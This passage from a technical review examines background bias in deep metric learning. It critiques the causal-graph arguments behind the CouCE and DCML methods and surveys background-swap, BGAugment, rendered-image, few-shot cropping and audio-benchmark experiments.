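The arrow from the prior to the spurious representation is the least obvious. Deng and Zhang justify it by pointing out that networks trained on datasets with different priors can represent the context of the same image quite differently. A network trained on tigers in forests and dogs in snow learns to separate green surroundings from white ones, but training on tigers in zoos would encourage this less.

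In CouCE's notation, the backdoor path is $X \leftarrow B \to Z \to M$. It runs from the image back to the dataset's mix of backgrounds, then to the background features that come from this mix, and from there into the embedding. $B$ lies on this path and $X$ does not influence it, so in this graph $B$ satisfies the backdoor criterion. Yuan and colleagues can therefore use the adjustment formula as it stands. Deng and Zhang write it with the spurious representation included:

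$$P(M \mid do(X)) = \sum_j P(M \mid X, S = I(X, d_j))\,P(d_j)$$

Here $d_j$ is one context environment, and $I$ gives the context representation of the image under that environment. DCML approximates this sum by reweighting the training images, and CouCE approximates its own sum with a dictionary of background features.

Yuan and colleagues also call the foreground nuisance a confounder in their introduction, but in their derivation they treat it only as a direct cause of the image. The derivation is more accurate, because in the path they give, $F \to X \to M$, the nuisance reaches the embedding only through the image, so there is no backdoor path to block. They handle the nuisance separately, by requiring similarities to stay stable when the foreground's appearance changes.

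### Problems with the graphs

The following objections are inferences from Pearl's definitions unless a source is cited. They are about the argument for the two methods, not about how well the methods work.

Both papers define the context prior at the level of the dataset, so it does not vary within one. This is a problem because training normally uses a single dataset. With only one value $d$, its probability is 1, the sum has one term, and the adjusted probability equals the observed one. Making the prior vary requires several datasets with different mixes of backgrounds, or artificial ones such as DCML's reweighted versions of the training set. The formula then averages over the conditions under which a network might have been trained. That is a coherent goal, but it differs from the tiger example, in which forest and zoo are the backgrounds of individual images.

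A related problem is that confounding cannot affect how a trained network embeds a given image. The network computes the embedding from the pixels alone, so a photo gets the same embedding whether an experimenter chose it or it turned up by chance. For a fixed network, $P(M \mid do(X = x))$ and $P(M \mid X = x)$ are therefore identical. The weights became biased during training because the background correlated with the class. Neither graph has a variable for the class, so neither can show this correlation directly.

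Suppose instead that $B$ means the background of each individual image. In the tiger example, the formula could be applied because $X$ specified only the animal, and tigers occurred in both places. In the two papers, however, $X$ is the whole image, including its background. A photo of a tiger in a forest has a forest background with probability 1, and that same photo never occurs with a zoo background. The formula needs $P(M \mid X, b)$ for every background in the collection, but this quantity is undefined for every background except the photo's own.

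Pearl defines identifiability for positive distributions, in which every combination of values has nonzero probability. Wang and colleagues worried about combinations that happened to be missing for particular classes, some of which a larger collection might have supplied. Here each image has only one background, so more photos would not supply the missing combinations of image and background.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge two similar obstacles. Backgrounds form a continuous space that nobody can list, and the training data don't pair images with background contexts. Even perfect background labels would give only one background per image. Editing the photo to put the tiger in a zoo would supply the missing case, as would redefining $X$ as the object alone. Both solutions require separating the object from the background, and CouCE aims to work without annotations that do this.

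The most serious problem is that an adjusted metric can still depend on the background, even when the formula has a definite value. This happens because setting $X$ removes the arrows into $X$ but leaves $X \to Z \to M$ in place. The table compares three hypothetical metrics on the same mix of images as before, with 90% of tigers and 10% of lions in forests. Each entry is the probability that an image counts as similar to the reference tiger.

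| What the metric uses | Tiger in forest / zoo | Lion in forest / zoo | Observed, tiger / lion | Adjusted, tiger / lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.85 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Animal and background | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
| Animal only | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.45 |

For the metric that uses only the background, the observed values make tigers look much more similar to the reference than lions, while the adjusted values correctly show that the animal makes no difference. But the adjusted values cannot distinguish a metric that uses both the animal and the background from one that uses only the animal. With the metric that uses both, a lion in a forest still passes the test more often (0.70) than a tiger in a zoo (0.40), which is the retrieval error the method was supposed to prevent.

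The graph was less of a problem in its earlier use by Yue and colleagues. They explicitly count the path through the middle variable as one of the ways the image causes the label, since any classifier has to represent an image through features it learned before. In the metric-learning graphs, however, the middle variable holds the unwanted features. Backdoor adjustment keeps the influence of these features on the metric, because that influence is part of the image's effect.

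### Other ways to state the goal

One alternative is to fix the spurious feature as well as the image. Pearl lists direct and indirect effects as a separate type of causal question from the effects of interventions. A controlled direct effect compares two settings of $X$ while holding an intermediate variable at the same value:

$$P(M \mid do(X = x), do(Z = z)) - P(M \mid do(X = x'), do(Z = z))$$

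In the tiger example, let $X$ be the animal and $Z$ the background. With $Z$ fixed at forest, the difference between tigers and lions is 0 for the metric that uses only the background and 0.20 for each of the other metrics. If all images had the same $Z$, differences in background could not change the ranking.

In both papers' graphs, $X$ and the spurious feature are the only direct causes of $M$ apart from random disturbances. Fixing both therefore cuts the backdoor path and makes averaging over backgrounds unnecessary. CouCE penalises overlap between an embedding and its estimated background features, which is arguably closer to fixing both variables than to backdoor adjustment. However, $Z$ is difficult to identify. If spread wings are included in the background features, as in the example from Wang and colleagues, removing $Z$ removes the wings too.

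A stricter goal is invariance, which requires the embedding to stay the same when only the background changes. Let $x(o, b)$ be an image of object $o$ in front of background $b$, and let $f$ be the network. Then the requirement is

$$f(x(o, b)) = f(x(o, b')) \quad \text{for all } o, b, b'$$

The metric that uses both animal and background fails the requirement, because a tiger's probability of passing falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when it moves from a forest to a zoo. For classifiers, a version of this requirement is called counterfactual invariance. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, describe it as whether the prediction for a given dog would change if the background were replaced. Researchers can check this on edited images without agreeing on a causal graph. A network that gives every image the same embedding would also satisfy the requirement, so it is only useful with a loss that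 keeps the classes apart.

Kavak and colleagues propose a model of their own in which the label causes the image. They argue that a dog looks like a dog whatever the lighting, the surroundings or the camera, so the arrow from label to image stands for a stable mechanism. The background can be connected to the label without being part of this mechanism, for example if most of the cats in a dataset are outdoors and most of the dogs indoors. The model has a set $\mathbf{Z}$ of such variables and another set $\mathbf{W}$ of variables through which the label affects the image indirectly. If $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $Y$ the label, the condition they want is

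$$\hat{Y} \perp \mathbf{W}, \mathbf{Z} \mid Y$$

This means that among images with the same label, the prediction is independent of the unwanted variables. They prove that under this condition the label has no indirect or spurious effect on the prediction, and that its direct effect is the same in every environment.

In the tiger example, the observed gap between tigers and lions is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 for the metric that uses animal and background. If every lion became a tiger and stayed where it was, the share that passes would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. The direct effect is therefore 0.20, and the other 0.40 arises because tigers and lions appear in different places. The metric violates the condition because tigers in forests and tigers in zoos get different results.

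DISCO trains towards the condition by adding a penalty based on conditional distance correlation, a measure that is zero exactly when two quantities are independent given a third. In the ICML version, Kavak and colleagues report results on six datasets that match or beat those of other methods for observed biases. The method is limited to observed biases because the penalty needs a record of the background for each training image. The theory also concerns predictions of a target that is known in training, so it does not establish that an embedding with this property for tigers and lions would have it for animals that the network has never seen.

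The earlier vision papers consider and reject an arrow from label to image. Zhang and colleagues believe that labels cause images only when the labels are very simple, such as the digits in a handwriting dataset. Yue and colleagues add that categories like lion and dog share features such as soft fur, and they regard labelling as reasoning from the image to a name.

Part of this disagreement may be about the word "label". A bird's species influences how it looks in the photo, while the annotator's label comes afterwards and depends on the photo. The species seems the more useful variable to put in the graph for the background problem. Species also influences where the bird lives, so the pond is behind a gull partly because the bird is a gull. That would place the pond at least partly in $\mathbf{W}$, and the condition from Kavak and colleagues covers both sets.

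### The graph as a guide to designing a loss

Defenders of the two methods could accept these objections and reply that the graph was meant only to identify what the embedding should not depend on, and the formula to suggest training across a more balanced mix of contexts. On this view, nobody needs an estimate of $P(M \mid do(X))$ for a particular photo, and researchers should judge the resulting loss function by how well it works.

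The segmentation work offers some support for this. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their improvement came just from giving the classifier an extra mask as input. The mask alone gave an overlap of 64.0%, slightly below the baseline of 64.3%, while the version built from the set of contexts reached 66.1%. The part of the method based on the graph therefore seems to have helped, even though average class outlines are a crude substitute for contexts.

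Pearl's theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a loss that is only inspired by the graph, and calling the loss causal is no evidence that the network ignores the background. Both groups claim more than inspiration. Deng and Zhang describe minimising their loss as equivalent to maximising $P(M \mid do(X))$, and Yuan and colleagues write that their penalty realises the backdoor adjustment when it approaches zero.

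Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that a method's success does not depend on how literally it follows the formula. On NICO, a plain ResNet-18 classified 42.6% of the test images correctly. Three existing methods split the training data using the true context labels, which comes closest to what the formula prescribes. Two of them scored about 41%, and the third scored 43.0%. Wang and colleagues' own method reached 45.8% with the same labels and 46.6% when it learned the splits itself. The true context labels therefore helped little without the rest of their design, which trains one part of the network to capture the context and another to do without it.

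## Experiments that replace or remove the background

A more direct way to check whether a network relies on the background is to change the background and see whether retrieval gets worse. Kobs and Hotho, who say they were the first to show background bias in deep metric learning, tested five losses this way. As a simple remedy, they also tried training on images with random backgrounds.

### The background-swap test

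Kobs and Hotho separate each object from its surroundings with U²-Net, a pretrained network that finds the object that stands out most in a picture. They assume that this is the object the photographer meant to show. They use the network to make a mask for every test image, with the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. For the new backgrounds, they chose 100 pictures without obvious foreground objects from the stock photo site Unsplash. These are mostly plain colours, colour gradients and abstract patterns.

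For an image $I$ with mask $M$ and a randomly chosen background $B$, the new image is

$$I' = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot B$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. On the object, $M$ is 1 and the pixel keeps its old colour. Elsewhere $M$ is 0 and the pixel takes the colour of the new background. Kobs and Hotho do this to the whole test set, so queries and database images both get new backgrounds, and then compute MAP@R again with the same network. They repeat the swap five times with fresh random backgrounds and average the results.

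The experiments use three ranking losses (contrastive, triplet and Multi Similarity, which weights pairs by how informative they are) and two classification losses (ArcFace and normalised softmax, which is CosFace without the margin). The network is a BN-Inception with 128-dimensional embeddings, and the settings for each loss come from the search by Musgrave and colleagues. The table gives MAP@R in percent for one ranking loss and one classification loss.

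| Dataset | Loss | Original images | Swapped backgrounds | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars-196 | Normalised softmax | 18.06 | 15.36 | 15% |
| Cars-196 | Contrastive | 15.22 | 13.31 | 13% |
| CUB-200-2011 | Normalised softmax | 20.18 | 12.41 | 39% |
| CUB-200-2011 | Contrastive | 20.27 | 12.47 | 38% |
| SOP | Normalised softmax | 41.52 | 7.67 | 82% |
| SOP | Contrastive | 37.98 | 4.17 | 89% |

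With the other three losses, accuracy falls by similar amounts, 13% to 16% on the cars, 36% to 40% on the birds and about 83% on SOP. (Kobs and Hotho put the relative drop on the cars at around 20%, which is higher than their own results imply.) The drops are similar for ranking and classification losses, and on SOP the two classification losses keep slightly more of their accuracy, so these results give no reason to think that proxies make the problem worse.

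In one example from SOP, they used image-editing software to change the background of a bicycle photo. When the background was white, the network returned only products on white backgrounds. When it was a brick wall, the network returned images with patterns resembling bricks.

This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' claim that CouCE's gain is smaller on SOP because product photos typically have clean backgrounds and therefore little background confounding. Even a plain backdrop can identify a product if other sellers used different backdrops.

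The swap also introduces misleading evidence, which may enlarge the drop on SOP. With 100 backgrounds and about 60,500 test images, each background appears behind roughly 600 images, nearly all of which show different products. A network that matches backgrounds will rank hundreds of these above the four or so correct images. Each background appears behind only about 59 bird images and 81 car images. A network that relies equally on background in each dataset could therefore lose more on SOP than on the birds, so the percentages are not directly comparable across datasets.

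### Training on random backgrounds

Kobs and Hotho's remedy, BGAugment, applies the same formula during training. Each time a training image is used, the program cuts out the object with its automatic mask and pastes it onto a random background. The backgrounds come from a second set of 100 Unsplash pictures, so the network never trains on the test backgrounds. Nothing else changes, and retrieval takes no longer than before because it uses ordinary photos.

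The table shows how much BGAugment changed MAP@R, in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for the original test images and the second for the swapped ones.

| Loss | Cars-196 | CUB-200-2011 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | +1.2 / +3.0 | −0.9 / +3.0 | −6.5 / +19.9 |
| Triplet | −0.1 / +1.8 | +0.3 / +4.4 | −7.1 / +15.3 |
| Multi Similarity | −3.2 / −0.8 | −0.3 / +3.4 | −7.0 / +17.5 |
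| ArcFace | −0.1 / +2.6 | +0.3 / +5.1 | −18.3 / +9.6 |
| Normalised softmax | +0.1 / +2.8 | +0.4 / +5.0 | −9.4 / +16.9 |

On swapped images, BGAugment helps in 14 of the 15 cases. For normalised softmax on SOP, it raises MAP@R from 7.67% to 24.60%. But on the original SOP images, the same network's score drops from 41.52% to 32.16%, and ArcFace loses nearly half of its accuracy. Most loss functions show no such drop on the bird and car datasets. Kobs and Hotho conclude that networks can perform well on these two datasets without using the backgrounds, but that the high scores on SOP were only possible by exploiting them.

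The exception is Multi Similarity on the cars, where BGAugment lowers accuracy on both kinds of image. It still makes the network less dependent on the background, since swapping the backgrounds lowers accuracy by 2.55 points without BGAugment and by only 0.13 with it. Accuracy may have fallen because Kobs and Hotho kept the settings that worked best for ordinary training and did not search for new ones.

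Differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little, because the five repeats vary only the test backgrounds and the published results don't include the spread across training runs. The 0.4-point gain for normalised softmax on the birds may therefore not be a real improvement, though BGAugment did no visible harm there.

### Measuring which pixels matter

Kobs and Hotho also checked which pixels affect the embedding. They started from an attribution map, which scores how strongly the embedding responds to each pixel. To make the map, they measured the distance between the embeddings of the image and a black image, then calculated how much a slight change in each pixel would change that distance. They averaged the results over several noisy copies of the image to make the map less erratic.

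They then compare the map with the object's mask. Let $f$ be the share of the image's area that the object covers, and $a$ the share of the total attribution that falls on the object. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, $a$ equals $f$ and the score is 0, however large the object is. If all of it falls on the object, the score is 1. An object that covers 40% of the image and receives 70% of the attribution gets a score of 0.5.

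| Loss | Training | Cars-196 | CUB-200-2011 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | ordinary | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Normalised softmax | BGAugment | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Contrastive | ordinary | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Contrastive | BGAugment | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

With ordinary training, the datasets rank in the same order as in the swap test, with SOP again the worst. BGAugment raises the score in every case except, again, Multi Similarity on the cars. These scores support the swap test results because the attribution maps come from unedited photos, so they cannot reflect a reaction to pasted backgrounds.

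A positive score means only that the object's share of the attribution is larger than its share of the picture's area. With a score of 0.07 and an object that covers 40% of the picture, 56% of the attribution would still fall on the background. Kobs and Hotho's interpretation that even the ordinary networks focus mostly on the object therefore doesn't follow from the positive averages.

The score is also a poor predictor of how much changing the background affects retrieval. After BGAugment, normalised softmax loses only 0.03 points when the cars' backgrounds are swapped, yet its score is 0.56, far below 1. The embedding can respond to background pixels without this changing which images rank first. The swap test is more relevant to a user who wants to find the right car.

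### What a standard score leaves out

The SOP results show that a standard benchmark score cannot measure reliance on background. Of the two normalised softmax networks, the one trained on ordinary photos scores more than nine points higher on the standard test but 17 points lower when the backgrounds change.

On the car images, a network's reliance on the background can also change while its score on the original test images stays almost the same. Normalised softmax scores 18.06% with ordinary training and 18.15% with BGAugment, but swapping the backgrounds lowers the first network's score by 2.70 points and barely changes the second's.

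A new method's higher score on the original images is no evidence that it relies less on backgrounds, because the gain could come from better recognition of the objects, better use of the scenes, or both. A lower score also doesn't prove that a method has failed to reduce this reliance. Researchers who claim a reduction need to change the backgrounds and report how much accuracy the method and its baseline each lose.

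Backgrounds may also distort comparisons between losses. On the original SOP images, normalised softmax leads the contrastive loss by 3.5 points, but the lead shrinks to 0.6 points when both are trained with BGAugment. Part of the original lead may have come from better use of the backgrounds, although BGAugment could also suit one loss better than the other.

Which score matters depends on the application. If a shop's customers search with photos from the shop's own listings, the network with 41.52% is better. The swap test only loosely resembles a search with customers' own photos, because it also puts random patterns behind the database images.

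### Masks and pasted edges

An automatic mask can cut off part of the object or leave some of the old background. Kobs and Hotho drew masks by hand for a random sample from each of the three datasets and measured how much of the true object the automatic mask covered. The average was above 90% for each dataset. They published the hand-drawn masks with their code.

This measure doesn't penalize leftover background, so a mask that covered the entire picture would score 100% even though the swap would then change nothing. Kobs and Hotho chose it because they considered keeping the object more important than removing all the background. Missing parts of the object make retrieval harder, which makes the network seem more reliant on background than it is. Leftover background helps the network and hides some of that reliance.

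The swapped images also look unnatural, with cut-out edges and light on the object that may not match the new scene. Part of the drop may occur because the network was trained on ordinary photos, not on such images. The cars give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Performance on them fell by at most 16% under the same procedure, so edges and mask errors are unlikely to account for a drop of more than 80% on SOP. The argument is weaker for the birds, because a mask can more easily miss their thin legs, beaks and tails.

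Another control would paste each object onto the background of a different photo from the same class. These images would have the same kinds of edges as the randomly swapped ones, but their backgrounds would still match the class. The difference in results between this test and the random swap would be a better estimate of how much the network uses the link between background and class. Kobs and Hotho don't report such a test.

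Their results probably overstate the benefit of BGAugment for the same reason. Its training images use the same mask generator and background website as the test images, so the network can adapt to the artefacts in advance. Some of the recovery from 7.67% to 24.60% may come from this exposure. On the original images, BGAugment is at a disadvantage because it replaces the background of every training image, while the test uses complete photos. The drop from 41.52% to 32.16% therefore combines the loss of a useful background cue with the effect of testing on an unfamiliar kind of image.

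The choice of new backgrounds also matters. A colour gradient behind a gull is unusual, but it is not associated with any other bird. The test therefore omits the harmful case from the tiger and wolf example, in which an animal appears in the usual surroundings of a different class. Swapping natural scenes between the bird images might cause larger errors.

Bhatt, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Effect of Incidental Correlations on Part-based Learning*, use masks without pasting. Their network learns one set of patterns for objects and another for backgrounds, and an extra loss pushes each set to respond in the matching part of a rough mask. The network needs no masks for new classes. They say the method is not sensitive to mask quality, which would be an advantage over BGAugment. However, they designed it for classification from a few examples, not for retrieval.

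### Whether random pasting is an intervention

Yuan and colleagues describe BGAugment as "observational data-level compensation" and contrast it with a causal intervention. This contrast seems mistaken in Pearl's own terms. BGAugment chooses the background behind each bird at random, so the species and the photographer's habits no longer influence it. This is the same kind of intervention as drawing lots for the farmers' plots.

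In the earlier example with two cues, training with random backgrounds makes the background cue right in only 50% of images. Its best weight therefore falls from 2.94 to $\ln 1 = 0$, while the object's weight stays at 2.20. If the background still affected the network's embeddings, it would spread the images of each class apart with no benefit.

Pasting also supplies the combinations of image and background that the adjustment formula needs but unedited photos lack. CouCE instead keeps the original background in every training photo and is designed to estimate the background's contribution from the network's features.

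The objection has some merit if it means that the intervention is imperfect. Leftover background still correlates with the class, as do traces of the old scene on the object itself, such as reflected light or the posture of a swimming bird. The stock pictures also differ from the scenes in which the network will have to work. BGAugment does not address pose or lighting, whereas CouCE is meant to address them as well as the background. These are reasons to want better editing or additional methods, but the background is still manipulated rather than merely observed.

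### Rendered cars

Computer graphics can set the background without masks or pasting. Kobs and colleagues used rendered images to test 14 networks that Musgrave and colleagues had trained on Cars-196 with different losses. They rendered 100,000 pictures of six car models and chose eleven properties for each one independently at random, including the car's colour and rotation, the height of the sun and the colour of the background. The properties had to be independent because, if every Tesla were red, the Teslas would appear to cluster by colour even in a network that ignored colour.

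For each property, they checked whether images that share a value lie close together. Suppose $R$ images share the query's background hue, and these make up a share $p$ of the dataset. Among the $R$ nearest neighbours of the query, chance alone would give $Rp$ images with the same hue. If the actual number is $h$, the score is

$$\frac{h - Rp}{\sqrt{Rp(1-p)}}$$

averaged over all queries. It expresses the excess over chance in standard deviations, which makes properties with different numbers of values comparable. Kobs and colleagues treat a score above 2.576 as significant at the 1% level.

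| Property | Normalised softmax | Contrastive | Pretrained network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 57.26 | 58.32 | 50.61 |
| Car rotation | 37.76 | 39.60 | 36.25 |
| Camera height | 19.43 | 20.92 | 20.75 |
| Sun elevation | 8.81 | 8.23 | 8.64 |
| Brightness of car colour | 5.44 | 4.72 | 4.48 |
| Background hue | 1.68 | 1.52 | 4.81 |
| Brightness of background | 2.31 | 2.09 | 6.80 |

The background has very little effect. Each of the ten hues appears in about 10,000 images, so about 1,000 of the 10,000 images nearest to a given image would share its hue by chance. A score of 1.68 corresponds to about 1,050 such images. With the same network, about 33% of the nearest images show the right car model, compared with 17% by chance.

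Training on Cars-196 also made the networks less sensitive to background colour than they were after pretraining on ImageNet. The gradient argument predicts this for a dataset that shows each car model in many places, because the background then does little to help identify the model. The result is also consistent with the small drop for cars in the swap test. The height of the sun mattered much more than the background, and Kobs and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all of the training photos show cars in full daylight.

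Classification losses gave the background slightly more influence than ranking losses. Their average score for hue is 2.23, compared with 1.62 for ranking losses. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to fewer than 20 extra images in 10,000. On SOP, attribution maps gave Kobs and colleagues the impression that classification losses respond more to the background, but they had no masks to check this. The later scores of Kobs and Hotho point slightly the other way, with 0.12 and 0.13 for the two classification losses and 0.07 to 0.11 for the ranking losses. These gaps are small compared with the variation between images, so the evidence doesn't favour either kind of loss.

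The maps show that which pixels matter to a network depends largely on its pretraining, and that training on birds changes this rather little. On the birds, the maps of networks trained with different losses have an average correlation of 0.90. The correlation between the maps of a trained network and one that has had no metric learning is 0.87.

A coloured backdrop is much simpler than a street or a showroom, so a network could ignore the colour and still respond to buildings or trees. The study also covers only cars, and the swap test found the least reliance on background in the car dataset.

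### Cropped objects in few-shot classification

In few-shot classification, a network has to recognise new classes from one or five labelled examples each, which is similar to retrieval on unseen classes. A common method averages the embeddings of each class's examples and assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average. To remove the background, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, cropped images by hand to the smallest rectangle around the object. They used a subset of miniImageNet, a collection of everyday photos, with 27 training classes of 100 images each and 20 new classes of 40 images each.

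One of their two models is a cosine classifier, which compares each image with one learned vector per class. It is a proxy loss with no margin and a scale of 1. They trained each model either on the original photos or on the crops, then tested each version on both photos and crops from the new classes.

Cropping the test images raised accuracy both for models trained on crops and for models trained on complete photos. The models trained on crops were much more accurate than the others on cropped test images, but slightly less accurate on complete ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this last result to the fact that models trained only on tight crops never had to find an object in a busy scene.

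Luo and colleagues found a simple way to reduce this weakness, which is also suspected in BGAugment. They showed the model the crop half of the time and the complete photo the other half, and the resulting models did fairly well on both kinds of test image. Kobs and Hotho did not try such a mixture. It might recover some of the accuracy that BGAugment loses on the original SOP images, but it would also let part of the link between background and class back into the training data.

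When tested on complete photos, the cosine classifier trained on crops trailed the one trained on complete photos by the most on three dog breeds. The gap was 12.0 points for malamutes, 10.3 for golden retrievers and 9.7 for dalmatians. Luo and colleagues attribute this to complex backgrounds, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the classifier trained on crops also trailed by 3 to 6 points on these breeds when the test images were crops.

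Besides removing the background, cropping centres and enlarges the object, which could matter a lot when the network's input is only 84 by 84 pixels. Some of the gain from cropping the test images may come from this better view. A rectangular crop also leaves some background in the corners. The swap test avoids the first problem because it keeps the object at its original size and position.

Because hand-cropping a full dataset takes too long, Luo and colleagues developed an automatic method that takes 30 random crops from each training image and groups similar crops within each class. It treats groups that occur in fewer than half of the class's images as background, assuming that photos of one class have the object in common. The method then trains on a mixture of likely object crops and complete photos. With five examples per class on the full miniImageNet, training this way raised the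 cosine classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 81.2% on complete photos and from 82.9% to 86.2% on crops.

With one example per class, three older methods that crop to the most eye-catching region scored 61.5%, 62.7% and 63.2% on complete photos, against 62.7% with no cropping and 64.8% with the proposed method. Poor object detection can therefore cancel the benefit of cropping. In a photo of a man walking a dog, the man may stand out more even though the label is "dog". BGAugment uses a newer and different kind of detector, U²-Net, but it also assumes that the labelled object is what stands out. The alternative of keeping whatever the photos have in common could keep the backdrop on SOP, where photos of a product often share one.

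Luo and colleagues conclude that background harms recognition of new classes, whereas the SOP results suggest that it can help a great deal. The results probably differ because background is a better clue to the class in SOP, where photos of the same eBay product tend to come from the same room. Photos of malamutes usually come from different places, and grass in the background could just as easily lead a model to match a malamute with a dalmatian.

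### A parallel in sound

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tests the same problem in audio. It mixes short recordings of events, such as coughing or a chainsaw, with background sounds, such as rain or church bells. Two sounds can be added together, so the benchmark needs no masks and has no cut-out edges. The background is always 8 decibels quieter than the event. The curators listened to the mixtures and kept 16,378 out of 50,116. The 38 kinds of event are split into 25 for training, 5 for validation and 8 for testing, and the same backgrounds occur in all three groups.

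In each test, a model gets one or five labelled examples of each of five new classes and must classify further recordings. In the matched condition, the examples and test recordings of a class have the same backgrounds. In the mismatched condition, the backgrounds differ, and a background from one class's examples may appear in another class's test recordings. Both conditions use mixtures made in the same way, so artefacts cannot explain a difference between them. This is an advantage over the swap test, which edits only one of its two sets of images.

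With five examples, every method lost accuracy in the mismatched condition. The accuracy of a small convolutional network that assigns each recording to the nearest class average fell from 71.9% to 61.2%. With one example, the gaps were smaller, and a few methods had none. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that more examples with the same backgrounds may strengthen the link between background and class.

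They also tested recordings without any background. Accuracy was higher than with mismatched backgrounds but lower than with matched ones, so familiar backgrounds helped and mismatched ones hurt. In a harder version, every background from one class's examples also appeared behind the test recordings of all the other classes, and accuracy fell further. This supports the suspicion that part of the drop on SOP came from the hundreds of wrong products that shared the query's new background.

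To show whether larger models avoid the problem, the next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four large pretrained audio models with matched and mismatched backgrounds. Abu Ayoub and colleagues kept these models fixed and changed only the rule that turns embeddings into decisions.

| Decision rule | CLAP | AudioMAE | AST | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class average | 95.3 / 87.0 | 93.1 / 80.0 | 95.9 / 87.4 | 94.7 / 85.0 |
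| Cosine classifier | 95.3 / 86.6 | 94.4 / 82.1 | 96.4 / 87.3 | 94.9 / 84.5 |
| Label propagation | 97.4 / 95.7 | 97.5 / 95.1 | 97.6 / 95.1 | 98.2 / 96.7 |

The large models are far more accurate, partly because their pretraining data covered the kinds of sound in the test, so these classes were not really new to them. But they still lose 8 to 13 points with the first two rules. They never trained on the benchmark, so they cannot have learned its pairings of events and backgrounds. Their embeddings only need to represent the background for the labelled examples to create a misleading link between background and event.

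Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain the gap by saying that changing the background mostly alters an embedding's length and leaves its direction largely intact. If this were the main cause, rules based on cosine similarity should do much better, since they ignore length. For the large models they don't, with gaps of 8.7 to 12.2 points for the cosine classifier and 8.3 to 13.0 for the nearest class average. This matters for image retrieval because most systems already scale embeddings to length one, which evidently does not remove the background's influence.

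Label propagation reduces the gap to between 1.5 and 2.6 points. It uses all the test recordings together, passing labels between similar ones, so a cough with an unfamiliar background can get its label through other coughs. A search engine that answers one query at a time has no such batch, although it might use the images in its database instead. On the small networks trained from scratch, label propagation also had smaller gaps than the nearest class average, but lower accuracy in both conditions (56.6% and 54.6% for the small convolutional network).

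## Deep Causal Metric Learning, which reweights the training images

BGAugment needs a mask for every training image. Deng and Zhang designed DCML to work without masks, edited pictures or background labels. It uses only the training photos, their class labels and weights that it learns for the photos.

### Environments made from weights

DCML turns one training set into $k$ environments by giving image $i$ a weight $w_{ij}$ in environment $j$. The loss in environment $d_j$ is the weighted sum of the CosFace losses $K$:

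$$L_{env}(d_j) = \sum_i w_{ij}\,K(h_i, y_i, c), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij} = 1$$

Suppose a training set has 100 photos of tigers, 90 in forests and 10 in zoos. In the first environment, each forest photo gets a weight of 0.1 and each zoo photo gets 0.9, so the forest photos and the zoo photos have a total weight of 9 each. In the second environment, the weights are swapped, so the forest photos have a total weight of 81 and the zoo photos have a total of 1.

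The two environments together still give forests a total weight of 90 and zoos 10. Since each image's weights sum to one, the losses of all the environments add up to the ordinary loss, provided they use the same embedding. So the weights alone don't balance the backgrounds, and any effect has to come from extra terms that compare the environments.

As Deng and Zhang argue, reweighting changes the mix of contexts because different photos contain different contexts. But it also changes the mix of poses, lighting and plumage.

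### The invariance penalty

The main extra term comes from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed for several datasets, or environments, that show the same concept with different biases. IRM aims to learn a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. If the background is a reliable cue in one environment and a poor one in another, the best classifier relies on it more in the first, so no single classifier is optimal in both. A representation without the background avoids this conflict.

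Finding the best classifier for every environment at each training step is impractical. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the model's output by a dummy classifier $w$ fixed at 1, and add a penalty:

$$\sum_j \Big[L_j + \alpha\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1} L_j\big\|^2\Big]$$

The gradient measures how the loss in environment $j$ would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1. It is zero if the model's scores are already the right size for that environment. A positive gradient means the model is overconfident there, and a negative one means it is underconfident.

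To illustrate this with the earlier two-cue example, suppose there are two equally large environments. The object cue is right in 90% of images in both, while the background cue is right in 95% of images in one and 75% in the other. The next table compares three models, each with the weights that best fit the two environments together.

| Cues used | Average loss | Gradient in the two environments | Average squared gradient |
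|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 0.325 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 0.423 | −0.173 / 0.173 | 0.0301 |
| Both | 0.221 | −0.026 / 0.026 | 0.0007 |

Ordinary training would choose the model with both cues. The penalty on that model is tiny, so the object-only model has the lower total of loss and penalty only if $\alpha$ is above about 150. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski note that the penalised version matches the original goal only when the coefficient is infinite. The figure of 150 does not carry over to DCML, which sums losses over images instead of averaging them, but the example shows that a network trained with an invariance penalty may still use the background.

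DCML uses the same penalty with a "dummy class proxy" set to 1. Deng and Zhang do not state where this dummy enters the loss. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so if the dummy is a single number, it has to multiply the scores, not the proxies.

### Attention and the full objective

DCML also tries to remove background features from the embedding directly. Deng and Zhang assume that for each image there is a mask $m$, with entries between 0 and 1, that picks out the spurious part of the features $h$. Subtracting this part leaves

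$$h - m \odot h = a \odot h, \qquad a = 1 - m$$

A small additional network, the attention net, computes $a$ from the image's features. One part assigns a weight to each position in the last feature map, so it could in principle give little weight to the area around a bird. The training data do not mark which positions show the bird. Another part assigns a weight to each channel, or type of feature.

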